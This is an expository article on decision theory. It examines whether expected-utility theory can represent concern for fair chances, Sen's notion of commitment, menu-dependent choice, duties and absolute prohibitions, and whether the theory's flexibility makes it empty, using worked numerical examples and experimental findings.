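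Another answer leaves the outcomes unchanged and rejects the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, which is narrower than the moral doctrine of the same name. The assumption implies that the parent must treat the situation after the toss the same as the situation before it. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina replied that arguments of this kind beg the question because they assume that possibilities that did not come about are irrelevant to the choice. That is very close to assuming the independence axiom, which these agents reject.

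Bradley and Stefánsson also defend the parent. A person can avoid inconsistency by sticking to a plan whatever happens, or by predicting their own later choices and planning around them. Most decision theorists think that rationality requires the second. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that even someone who does this can care about chances without being inconsistent, because they can have good reason to take the past into account. Here, the parent can take into account that Leo had a half-chance, even though he lost the toss.

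### Fair chances in the standard models

The parent in this example has no stake in the result. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, showed that the same conflict arises when people divide money between themselves and someone else. Each pair in their example lists the chooser's payoff first and the other person's second.

- Between (8, 5) and (7, 7), the chooser finds (8, 5) at least as good.
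- The chooser prefers a coin toss between (1000, 0) and (7, 7) to a coin toss between (1000, 0) and (8, 5).

The chooser will not give up $1 to give the other person $2 when that is the only choice to make. But if a coin toss would give the chooser $1,000 and the other person nothing on heads, it seems only fair for the chooser to be more generous on tails.

No utility function over these payoffs can represent both preferences. If u(8, 5) ≥ u(7, 7), then

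½u(1000, 0) + ½u(8, 5) ≥ ½u(1000, 0) + ½u(7, 7),

which contradicts the second preference. The two coin tosses have the same result on heads, and independence says that a shared result cannot affect the ranking.

The conflict also arises when the chooser is the one who might lose out. Someone might prefer (7, 7) to (8, 5), yet choose (8, 5) as the tails outcome of a coin toss if heads would give the other person $1,000 and the chooser nothing. Fudenberg and Levine prove that independence rules out both patterns, whatever the amounts. They assume independence only for fair coin tosses, so the result also applies to some theories that reject expected utility but treat a probability of one half in the ordinary way.

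Five standard models of social preferences have this problem, namely those of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, Charness and Rabin, Andreoni and Miller, and James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. They each assign a utility to every pair of payoffs. The obvious way to extend them to lotteries is to average those utilities, which makes them expected-utility theories. For example, a person with Fehr and Schmidt's function who loses 0.3 units of utility for each dollar they are ahead values (8, 5) at 7.1, (7, 7) at 7 and (1000, 0) at 700. A coin toss between (8, 5) and (1000, 0) is then worth 353.55, and one between (7, 7) and (1000, 0) is worth 353.5, so this person prefers the first toss, which is less equal. Redescription could allow for the opposite preference by distinguishing $7 each from $7 each after a toss that might have given the chooser $1,000. But the five functions can't make that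 distinction, because they depend only on the two payoffs.

A second way to extend the models is to average the money first and then apply the function. The inequality-averse dictator with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 prefers $8 each to $7.50 for themselves and $12 for the other person. Suppose a coin toss gives the dictator $20 and the other person nothing on heads, and the dictator chooses between those two divisions for tails. If tails gives $8 each, the average payoffs are $14 and $4, with a utility of 14 − 0.4 × 10 = 10. If tails gives $7.50 and $12, the averages are $13.75 and $6, with a utility of 13.75 − 0.4 × 7.75 = 10.65. The dictator now chooses the generous division because the other person would otherwise have poor prospects. The method therefore allows for a concern with fair chances, but it violates independence.

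### Fair chances and fair results

Averaging the money first also ignores whether people end up with equal amounts. In one lottery, heads gives both people $1 and tails gives both nothing. In another, heads gives $1 to the chooser only and tails gives $1 to the other person only. Each person's average payoff is 50 cents in both lotteries, so someone who looks only at averages must be indifferent between them. But many people prefer the first lottery, which guarantees that neither person ends up with more than the other.

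Fudenberg and Levine's second result generalises this. They suppose that the chooser's attitude to their own risks does not depend on what the other person gets, and that the chooser does not care which results go with heads and which with tails. No transitive preferences can meet both conditions and still favour the lottery with equal results.

To prove this, suppose the other person wins on tails and the chooser would also rather win on tails, so that both win or lose together. By the first condition, the chooser must still prefer to win on tails when the other person wins on heads. Exactly one of them then wins, and the chooser prefers this to winning on heads, where both would win or lose together. Since the labels on the coin's sides don't matter, the chooser prefers unequal results to equal ones, which contradicts the initial supposition.

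Expected utility can represent this kind of fairness. The dictator with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 values the lottery with equal results at ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and the other at ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (−0.8) = −0.1. Whether results are equal, unlike whether chances are fair, depends only on who ends up with what, so a function of the two payoffs can represent it. However, this dictator's attitude to their own risks depends on what happens to the other person.

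### Weighing the two together

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two ways of averaging. His example is a man who finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He can go to the game secretly and feel guilty, or tell his brother and toss a coin for the ticket, in which case he will envy his brother if he loses. Saito's function is

V = δ × U(average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (average of U),

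where U is Fehr and Schmidt's function and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances as opposed to equal results. When nothing is left to chance, V is the same as U.

Let the ticket be worth 1, with α = 1 for envy and β = 0.6 for guilt. If the man keeps it, his utility is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With the coin, the average payoffs are ½ each, so the first part of the function is worth ½. The second part is worth ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−1) = −0.3, because he ends up either guilty or envious. The coin toss is therefore worth

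0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ) = 0.8δ − 0.3,

which is at least 0.4 when δ is at least 0.875. He must care a great deal about equal chances to toss the coin, since he gives up half of his chance of going to the game. If his envy is twice as strong, with α = 2, the threshold rises to about 0.92.

Experimenters could measure δ directly with a coin toss that gives the chooser nothing and makes the other person gain or lose $1. Both people's expected payoffs are zero, although their actual payoffs always differ. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the toss is worth −0.8(1 − δ) to the chooser. If the chooser finds it as bad as each person losing 20 cents, δ must be 0.75.

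Saito also shows which axioms lead to this function. He weakens the independence axiom, requiring only that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with a result that gives everyone the same amount, because such a mixture does not change who is ahead. He also requires that a lottery at least as good as another in both its chances and its results be at least as good overall. People with these preferences violate the full independence axiom whenever they dislike inequality and δ is above zero.

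The model still has trouble explaining some choices, such as a man keeping a 70% chance of the ticket for himself. If envy is stronger than guilt, a man who chooses the odds will take either an even chance or the whole ticket, unless he is exactly indifferent.

### Can a dislike of coin tosses restore the axioms?

Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, look for a way to keep the axioms. They compare a two-player game with a decision problem in which one player, Alice, faces the same options and payoffs alone. Her selfish utility is her utility in the decision problem. Her social utility is the difference between her utility in the game and her selfish utility.

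In their example, Alice and Bob each choose left or right, and Bob decides by tossing a coin. Alice loses 1 unit of social utility whenever her expected payoff differs from Bob's.

| Alice's choice | Expected payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Selfish utility | Social utility | Utility in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5, 10 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 15, 10 | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| Toss a coin | 10, 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

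If Alice maximises expected utility in the game, tossing a coin must have a utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 14 = 9. The toss has a social utility of 0, so its selfish utility must also be 9. But if she also maximised expected utility when nobody else was involved, its selfish utility would be ½ × 5 + ½ × 15 = 10. Alice can therefore satisfy the axioms in the game only if her selfish dislike of tossing coins exactly cancels her social reason for tossing one.

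The general theorem assumes that Alice's utility in the game is an expected utility. Her selfish utility is then also an expected utility if and only if her social utility from a mixed choice is the average of her social utilities from the choices it mixes. This condition does not hold if she wishes for equal chances. In the example, her social utilities from left and right average −1, but her social utility from the coin toss is 0.

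This helps little with Diamond's parent. It is hard to see why a dislike of coin tosses in private should exactly match a liking for them in company. Even if it did, the coin would be worth 9 to Alice, less than the 14 she gets from choosing right. Her social preference would never show up as a strict preference for tossing the coin, whereas the parent strictly prefers to toss it.

### Do people choose fair lotteries?

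Fudenberg and Levine point to draft lotteries as a sign that people care about fair chances. Experiments provide more direct evidence. Saito reports that Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni asked 60 people to choose between receiving €1, giving €1 to the Red Cross, and an even chance of each. A quarter chose the even chance. Expected-utility maximisers have no reason to do this unless they find keeping the euro and giving it away equally good, and it would be surprising if a quarter of the group did. The researchers found little of this behaviour in similar choices that affected only the chooser.

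Even so, some people who choose a lottery may not be doing so for fairness. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable share of people randomise in every kind of question, even when one option is plainly better.

Other experiments test whether people care about chances or results. Cettolin, Riedl and Tran (2016), in *Giving in the Face of Risk*, paired 298 students at Maastricht University. Both members of a pair earned money by positioning sliders on a screen, and one then divided the total, usually €16. The students could not choose a coin toss. One experiment varied the risk attached to the gift but kept its average value the same. In the riskiest version, the recipient had a 20% chance of getting five times the gift and otherwise got nothing.

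Someone who cared only about average payoffs would give the same amount whatever the risk. Among the 66 pairs that Cettolin and colleagues analysed, the average gift was €3.70 without risk and €3.00 in the riskiest version. The share of givers who split the money equally fell from 23% to 6%. Smaller risks made no significant difference to the average gift. In a second experiment, with 71 pairs, the givers bore the risk themselves. They gave an average of €4.17 without risk and €3.99 in the riskiest version, with no clear trend in between.

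Cettolin and colleagues think that a mix of concern for chances and for results, as in Saito's model, fits the first experiment fairly well once they also allow for risk aversion. It fits the second less well. Brock, Lange and Ozbay, in *Dictating Risk*, likewise found that neither concern alone could explain their results. People who gave more in an ordinary dictator game were more likely to equalise chances, but they generally gave less when the recipient bore a risk. In an experiment by Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec, people sharing their chances of winning a prize gave away more when the two people's draws were independent than when they were linked, so they were not considering the odds alone.

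### What people do after the draw

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, tested whether people stand by a fair draw. In their example, twenty lottery tickets, ten red and ten blue, are to be divided between two equally deserving households, and one ticket will win a cash prize. Household A already has all the red tickets, through no effort of its own. Most people give all the blue tickets to household B, so each household has an even chance. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again, most split them equally.

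This is close to tossing the parent's coin a second time. Changing the division this way gives household A a 75% chance of winning overall, made up of 50% from the red tickets plus half of the 50% chance that a blue ticket wins. If the aim was to give each household an even chance from the start, the change defeats that aim.

Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. People might want even odds at every stage, so their wishes change as the draw goes on. If they foresee this, they should want to commit in advance. Or they might follow a simple rule, such as treating the two households equally whenever there are tickets to divide. They should then want to stay flexible so they can apply it again. About 40% of the subjects strictly preferred to commit and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. But the subjects who tended to change their divisions were more likely to want flexibility,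 and many of those who chose to commit may only have wanted to avoid answering twice.

The researchers also asked people to plan the second division before the draw. Many gave all their tickets to B but left instructions to divide them equally if one of those tickets won. They were told nothing new between the two decisions, so a change of mind cannot explain this. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable wish to follow the rule. These people care about dividing the tickets equally each time they act, even when the two divisions together leave household A with three times B's chance of winning.

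## Can expected utility represent duty and acts valued for their own sake?

Many people in the lottery-ticket experiment wanted to follow a rule of equal division even when it produced unequal odds. People also keep promises, tell the truth and do their share of a job because they think they ought to. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that economic theory had no proper place for such motives. The fool of his title has a single ranking of options, which economists use to describe what he wants, what is good for him, what he thinks he should do and what he chooses.

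### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. Someone who becomes ill on hearing about the torture of strangers feels sympathy, because other people's welfare affects their own. Their concern is commitment if hearing about it leaves them no worse off, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

Two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. When asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. Sen observes that this reply would be right if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure would then have made up for the smaller apple. The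 first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness and expected the same politeness in return.

In the narrow sense, a person acts from commitment when they choose an option that they believe gives them lower expected welfare than another available option. This definition leaves out a woman who returns a lost wallet because she thinks it is her duty, if keeping it would have made her feel so guilty that returning it was also better for her. Sen therefore offered a wider definition, which includes her if she would still have returned the wallet in some situation where doing so was not best for her, for instance if she could have taken a pill against guilt.

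Sen thought that acting from sympathy was egoistic in one sense, because the helper shares in the other person's pleasure. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, replies that a helper can gain from an act without aiming at the gain. He concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason for the choice, not in the choice's expected effect on the chooser's welfare.

Sen accepted that commitment matters little when people buy groceries, but it matters more for public goods such as roads and parks, which many people can use at once. Suppose a town asks residents how much a new park would be worth to them and taxes them according to their answers. Each resident gains by understating this value, and if they all do so, the town may reject a park worth building. Residents committed to answering honestly avoid this problem.

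### Acting on someone else's goals

Sen said that commitment involves choosing against one's own preferences. Whether this is a problem for expected-utility theory depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is a judgement about what is best for oneself, people clearly do choose against their preferences. But a utility function can also represent other concerns. Suppose a woman would get 10 units of welfare from a holiday and 4 from nursing her neighbour. If she assigns another 8 units of utility to her neighbour being nursed, then nursing has a utility of 12 and the holiday has 10, so she maximises utility by nursing her neighbour.

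From 1985, Sen made the stronger claim that people's choices do not always reflect their own goals (Peter and Schmid, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, 2005). Philip Pettit, in "Construing Sen on Commitment" (2005), calls the two kinds of commitment goal-modifying and goal-displacing. The woman who nurses her neighbour has a goal-modifying commitment, because the neighbour's recovery has become one of her goals. A person with a goal-displacing commitment sets their own goals aside and acts on somebody else's.

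In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes an airline passenger enjoying the sunshine in a window seat. A neighbouring passenger asks the first to lower the blind so that he can see a computer game on his screen. The first passenger thinks the game is silly and that the man would do better to read the news, but lowers the blind anyway. Sen denies that the passenger has thereby adopted the goal of helping the man to play. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider one another's goals and to follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals.

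Pettit accepts that commitment is common but finds the goal-displacing kind mysterious, because anyone who acts intentionally is trying to bring something about, and that is their goal. The passenger may not care about the game, but does want to let the neighbour decide how to spend his own time, or to be considerate. In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd describes this as a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside the agent, the act is not really the agent's own, but if it comes from inside, the agent's goals have not been displaced. Cudd responds with a broader theory of agency that allows for both kinds of commitment.

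Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen in a paper in the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. He accepts that nobody can pursue another individual's goal without making it their own, but argues that people also have shared goals, which cannot be reduced to a collection of individual ones. Two people singing a duet, for example, want to sing it together, and each sings a part as a contribution to that shared goal.

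The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had developed a similar idea in 2001. She argued that people act from commitment when they see themselves as members of a group and follow a principle that it would be rational for the group to adopt. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player who asks "What should I do?" sees that defecting is better whatever the other does, since it gives 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who ask "What should we do?" compare the joint plans, find that cooperating is best, and each do their part.

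An expected-utility theorist can represent this choice by adding, say, 3 units of utility for doing one's part. Cooperating then gives 6 if the other player cooperates and 3 if the other defects, while defecting still gives 5 or 1, so each player cooperates whatever the other does. This reproduces the cooperation, but Anderson's players reason differently. They start with the best plan for the group and work out their own parts from it, without needing a separate liking for cooperation.

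### Preference as an overall ranking

Hausman rejects Sen's conclusion on different grounds. He proposes that economists use "preference" only for a person's overall ranking of the options. Commitments then help shape that ranking, as tastes and sympathies do. On this usage, the woman who gives up her holiday would enjoy going more but prefers to stay. Nobody who acts as they think best overall chooses against their preferences.

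Sen said in 1977 that he had no strong views about the correct use of the word "preference". He objected to using it in two senses at once, so that "people choose what they prefer" and "people prefer what is better for them" seem to prove that people choose what is better for them. That inference also fails under Hausman's definition. An economist who adopts this definition can keep the formal theory, but can no longer treat every choice as evidence of what makes the chooser better off.

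The remaining disagreement is about how much a single ranking can explain. Sen suggested that people also rank their possible rankings. A man may choose meat over vegetables every day and still wish that he preferred vegetables, but his overall ranking of dinners doesn't reveal the wish. Anderson thinks the ranking leaves out information about identity, since the same person may reason as an individual at the market and as a member of a union during a strike. These points show that someone who knows only the ranking may not be able to predict what happens when the person's commitments or loyalties change, though they don't show that Hausman's ranking is inconsistent.

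### When the menu matters

In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), Sen turned from motives to the consistency of choice. Suppose a dinner guest would like an apple. The guest takes one if two are left in the bowl, but takes nothing if only one is left, because taking the last apple would be rude.

When a second apple is available, the guest chooses the apple over nothing, so u(apple) must be greater than u(nothing). When there is no second apple, the guest chooses nothing over the apple, so u(nothing) must be greater than u(apple). No function that assigns a fixed number to each option can represent both choices.

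The guest has violated contraction consistency, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a large menu still choose it when other options are removed. The choices also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, the rule behind Samuelson's method of inferring preferences from behaviour. But the guest has done nothing foolish, since, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* points out, someone who wants both to eat an apple and to avoid looking greedy can violate the weak axiom while pursuing those aims consistently.

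To restore consistency, we can describe the outcomes more fully:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Eating an apple and leaving one for others | 3 |
| Eating nothing | 2 |
| Eating the last apple | 1 |

The guest now chooses the best available outcome from each menu. Taking an apple from a full bowl and taking the last one are different outcomes, so contraction consistency no longer requires the guest to treat them alike. This makes the theory harder to test. Two different menus may now have no outcomes in common except eating nothing, so an observer has fewer chances to find inconsistent choices.

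A menu can also provide information. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes his beliefs about the host. Suppose he values an hour with a pleasant host at 5, an hour with a dangerous one at −5, and going home at 0. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is dangerous, tea is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. If the offer of cocaine raises that chance to 90%, tea is worth −4 and he leaves. We can explain his choice without assuming he cares about the menu itself.

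People sometimes care who makes a choice as well as what is chosen. Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but who would not rush over to take it. The guest would sit in the same chair either way, so an expected-utility theorist must treat "sitting there because the host insisted" and "sitting there because I grabbed the chair" as different outcomes, much as the parent's utility function had to distinguish a treat won in a fair draw from one handed over.

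Sen recognised that a rule people impose on themselves can often be written as if it were a preference, but he thought this formal equivalence left out something a social scientist would want to know. A guest who avoids the best chair may dislike sitting in it, or may want it but be following a rule against grabbing it. If the host tells everyone to sit where they like, only a guest who was following the rule has a new reason to take the chair.

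### Things done for their own sake

A golfer wants the ball to go into the hole but would not be satisfied with carrying it there by hand. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The obstacles are part of what the player wants, so avoiding them would spoil the game.

Friendship also depends on more than results. In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a patient recovering in hospital who enjoys a visit from Smith until it becomes clear that Smith came only because he thought it was his duty. The patient has had company, but the visit lacks something a friend would have provided. A utility function can rank visiting out of affection above visiting out of duty, but Smith cannot simply choose to feel affection.

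In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper argues that classical utility theory treats all of an agent's particular ends as means, because it takes happiness or the satisfaction of desire to be the one ultimate end. This is a general version of the worry that a utility maximiser could never be a good friend, because such a person would visit friends in order to maximise utility. A friendship is a means if a person works at it only because it leads to happiness. A deep friendship could instead be wanted for itself, as part of what makes a life happy.

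That criticism applies to theories in which utility is something people pursue, but not to a utility function that only represents a ranking. We can even use such a function to describe what it means for a swimmer to value swimming for itself. Suppose her utilities are as follows:

| | Good health | Poor health |
|---|---|---|
| Swims | 10 | 3 |
| Doesn't swim | 7 | 0 |

If a pill guaranteed good health whether or not she swam, she would still swim, since 10 is more than 7. Someone who swam only for health would have the same utility in both rows and would be happy to give it up. (A hedonist could still say that she swims for the pleasure of it.)

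Piper expects this kind of reply and argues, using the example of a swimmer, that the value of swimming is either some utility the swimmer tries to increase by swimming or has no place in the theory. The table avoids both halves of this dilemma, because it gives swimming a value without making it a means to anything, and the row affects the choice. Another of Piper's examples is Ruby, who forbears because that is the natural and dignified way for her to act, aside from any consequences. The table doesn't explain why Ruby or the swimmer values the act. A separate objection is that a theory that can add a row for anything may explain very little.

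### Where to put the value of an act

The standard theories differ in how easily they can include the value of an act. Savage divided a decision into states of the world, outcomes and acts, and defined an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state are therefore the same act and must have the same value. If it matters to someone that they kept a promise, "I kept my promise" has to be part of the outcome.

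Including how an outcome came about in its description creates a technical problem. Suppose Nora has promised to visit a friend in hospital, who may be asleep when she arrives. One possible outcome is "Nora keeps her promise and they have a good talk". Savage's theorem requires her to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including an impossible act that leads to this outcome even if her friend sleeps all evening. Adding more detail about how outcomes came about increases the number of impossible acts she has to rank.

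Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating acts, states and outcomes as the same kind of thing, namely propositions that may be true or false. The value of an act A, when either S₁ or S₂ must be true, is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × V(A and S₂),

where P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given that the agent does A. Because A appears inside the values on the right, doing A can matter in its own right.

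Suppose there is a 40% chance that Nora's friend will be awake. A good talk is worth 6 to her, sitting beside a sleeping friend is worth 0, and an evening at home is worth 3. If she cared only about these, visiting would be worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.4 and she would stay at home. If keeping her promise is worth another 4 whether or not her friend is awake, visiting is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4,

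and she goes.

One drawback of Jeffrey's framework is that an agent's preferences usually don't determine a single set of probabilities, whereas in Savage's theory they do. Another is that it can favour an act that is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it, because the formula uses probabilities conditional on the act. Decision theorists who object to this have developed causal versions of the theory, which can also include the act in what the agent values.

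### Prohibitions and small risks

Some people think that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Suppose an accountant believes this about lying. She can turn down an assignment at a small loss, with a utility of −1, or accept it and run a risk p that she will end up telling a lie, with a utility of −1000. If she accepts and does not lie, her utility is 0. Accepting has an expected utility of −1000p, so she should accept whenever

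−1000p > −1, or p < 0.001.

To avoid a trivial loss, she will therefore accept a one-in-2,000 chance of lying. If we change −1000 to −1,000,000, she will still accept a one-in-two-million chance. Any finite number leaves some risk of lying that she should take.

This follows from the continuity axiom. The accountant prefers no loss and no lie (A) to a small loss (B), and prefers the small loss to a lie (C). Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be as good as B. With the utilities above, that gamble gives a 99.9% chance of A and a 0.1% chance of C. Someone with an absolute prohibition on lying would prefer B to every gamble that includes C, however unlikely the lie, and so would violate the axiom.

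Setting the utility of a lie to minus infinity does not help. An option with a 1% chance of a lie and one with a 99% chance would both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the accountant would have no reason to prefer the first. If every job carried even a tiny chance that she would lie, she could not choose between jobs.

A lexical ranking works better. It orders options the way a dictionary orders words, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match. The accountant compares the chance of a lie first and considers everything else only to break ties. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other axioms but not continuity can be represented by a list of expected utilities, compared in order of priority.

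Taken literally, lexical priority is extremely demanding. Suppose the accountant can take a job that would make her rich, with a 0.10% chance that she will lie, or one that would ruin her, with a 0.09% chance. Under lexical priority, she must take the second. Since few options carry exactly the same risk of lying, other considerations would hardly ever affect her choice.

She could instead ignore risks below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith identified a problem with this in 2006. If two assignments each carry an independent 0.06% risk of a lie, she may accept each one when she considers them separately. But accepting both carries a risk of about 0.12%, which is above the threshold. So whether she may accept both depends on whether she counts them as one decision or two.

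A defender of absolute prohibitions can reply that nobody lies by accident. The accountant can accept the assignment and refuse to lie if the occasion arises, so p is the probability that she will break her rule. Someone with complete self-control can set p to zero and avoid the problem. This reply does not work for a prohibition on killing innocent people, because a driver or a surgeon can kill someone without intending to. Avoiding every such risk would rule out most of ordinary life.

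In many practical cases, a large finite number gives the same choices as a lexical ranking. Suppose any two of the accountant's options either carry the same chance of a lie or differ in that chance by at least one in a million, and the expected value of everything else never differs by more than 100. If a lie has a utility below −100 million, even the smallest difference in risk outweighs everything else. The two models differ only when the risks are closer together or the other stakes are higher.

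### Rewriting duties as goals

Even without any uncertainty, a duty not to lie differs from a goal of reducing the number of lies. Suppose the accountant could tell one lie that would prevent five colleagues from each telling a similar one. If her goal is to minimise the number of lies, she should lie. But most people who think lying is forbidden would say she should not. In 1974, Nozick drew this distinction for rights, contrasting rights as goals to promote with rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuing any goal.

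A utility function can represent the constraint by distinguishing her own lies from other people's. If her own lie has a utility of −1000 and each colleague's lie has a utility of −1, refusing to lie gives −5 rather than −1000, so she refuses. Philosophers call this translation consequentialising, because it turns a theory about duties into one about which consequences are best.

Dreier argued in 1993 that we can translate moral theories of duty in this way if we allow the ranking of outcomes to differ from person to person. The accountant ranks her own lie lowest, and each colleague does the same with theirs. Under a general recipe Douglas Portmore gave in 2007, whatever a theory of duty treats as relevant to whether an act is right also counts as relevant to how good the outcome is. He sees an advantage in preserving the idea that people may always bring about the best available outcome,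 which seems hard to deny, without requiring anyone to lie to prevent five lies.

Campbell Brown replied in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that some theories cannot be translated into consequentialist ones. He takes consequentialism to require one ranking of outcomes for everybody, which rules out Dreier's solution. He also points out that some theories allow moral dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. A consequentialist can't accept this when the number of available acts is finite, because at least one act must be at least as good as every other and is therefore permissible.

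Brown's first two objections matter less for decision theory than for ethics. The first matters less because a utility function represents one agent's preferences, so the accountant and her colleagues need not have the same one. The second matters less because a utility function represents what an agent would choose, and someone in a dilemma can prefer one wrong act to another.

Choices made over time raise a further problem. Suppose that by lying today, the accountant could prevent herself from telling five lies next week. If each of her lies has a utility of −1000, lying today gives −1000 and refusing gives −5000, so she should lie. Someone who thinks she must still refuse can give extra weight to the lie she would be telling now. But next week the extra weight would apply to a lie told then, so her ranking of the same outcomes would change. She would then have a separate utility function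 for each time she has to choose, and her plans for next week might conflict with what she wants when it arrives.

Even if a utility function can represent the accountant's duty not to lie, it doesn't show whether she refuses to lie because she ranks that outcome lowest or ranks it lowest because she thinks lying is wrong. The second explanation implies that her ranking would change if she became convinced that a particular lie was permissible, for example to protect a client from a violent husband.

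## If every motive fits, does the theory still say anything?

A utility function can represent a liking for fair draws, a refusal to take the last apple or a duty not to lie. Critics see this flexibility as a weakness. The economist Hodgson argues in *Altruism and morality* (2025) that economists can make utility maximisation fit any behaviour, so no evidence could refute it. He also argues that altruism contradicts utility maximisation. These claims are hard to combine, because a theory that fits any behaviour also fits altruistic behaviour.

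### Fitting everything and excluding altruism

Hodgson separates utility from payoffs. Payoff maximisation is testable, and as Hodgson noted in an earlier essay, many experiments have refuted it. But if someone chooses $4 over $5, an economist can still say that they maximise utility, perhaps because they enjoy losing or like to see others win. If a diner orders steak one evening and fish the next, the economist can suppose that they saw a report about mad cow disease in between. Samuelson wrote in 1937 that any observable behaviour might conceivably result from utility maximisation. Hodgson objects that behaviour could never disprove the assumption that people maximise utility, though he does not call it a tautology, since they might in fact be maximising nothing.

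Hodgson defines altruists as people who accept a possible net loss to themselves, even after counting any warm glow. Utility maximisers never willingly accept a loss of utility, so he concludes that people who gain utility by helping are serving themselves, and that economists who call them altruists have changed the meaning of the word.

One of his examples is a parent who dives into a freezing river to save a child. Whether the dive maximises utility depends on what "utility" means. If it means welfare and diving makes the parent worse off, the parent's altruism contradicts the theory, so the theory does not fit every behaviour. If utility only represents the parent's ranking of the options, the theory fits the dive.

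Hodgson's two claims are therefore true of different theories. A theory that uses utility only as a representation may be empty, but it allows for altruism. The theory that excludes altruism treats utility as personal benefit, and it isn't empty. Economists have encouraged confusion between the two by explaining generosity as a way to get a warm glow. But Hodgson also quotes Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing, who defend utility theory while denying that it describes people as trying to maximise utility.

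Hodgson's complaint that the theory doesn't explain motives is stronger. A government that wants people to pay their taxes needs to know whether they respond only to penalties or also to a sense of duty, and a utility function can represent either. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also denies that the preferences in these models explain choices in the way ordinary desires do. She argues that these preferences should only describe choices, and that we can then look for the desires behind a whole pattern of choices. Economists have applied the same models to rats and pigeons. Hodgson takes this as a sign that the models contain nothing specifically human, while Thoma thinks a model that can cover agents with very different psychologies is useful. But we can learn about motives from a pattern of choices only if the model doesn't fit every possible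 pattern.

### How to make a cycle disappear

Transitivity seems to rule something out, since it forbids circular preferences. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has no information that would explain this, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault.

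No utility function over the three shares can represent these preferences, because u(Fiat) would have to be greater than itself. But we can redescribe the outcomes so that each includes the share Herb turned down.

| Choice | What Herb takes | What he could have had |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat or Renault | Fiat instead of Renault: 1 | Renault instead of Fiat: 0 |
| Renault or Volkswagen | Renault instead of Volkswagen: 1 | Volkswagen instead of Renault: 0 |
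| Volkswagen or Fiat | Volkswagen instead of Fiat: 1 | Fiat instead of Volkswagen: 0 |

There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice, so the preferences can't form a cycle. A utility of 1 for each chosen outcome and 0 for each rejected one represents them. The same method works for any cycle. If we may always use it, no pattern of choices violates transitivity.

Redescription can protect independence as well. In 1953 the economist Allais proposed two choices, with prizes in millions of francs:

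- 100 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of 100, or a 10% chance of 500, with nothing otherwise.

Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. Let u(0) = 0. If utility depends only on the money, the first choice requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), or 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500),

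and the second requires exactly the opposite. But getting nothing might feel much worse to someone who has just turned down a certain fortune. If that outcome has a utility of −2, while u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2, the first gamble is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, which is less than 1. In the second choice, the chance of 500 is worth 0.12 and the chance of 100 is worth 0.11. Both of Allais's choices now maximise expected utility.

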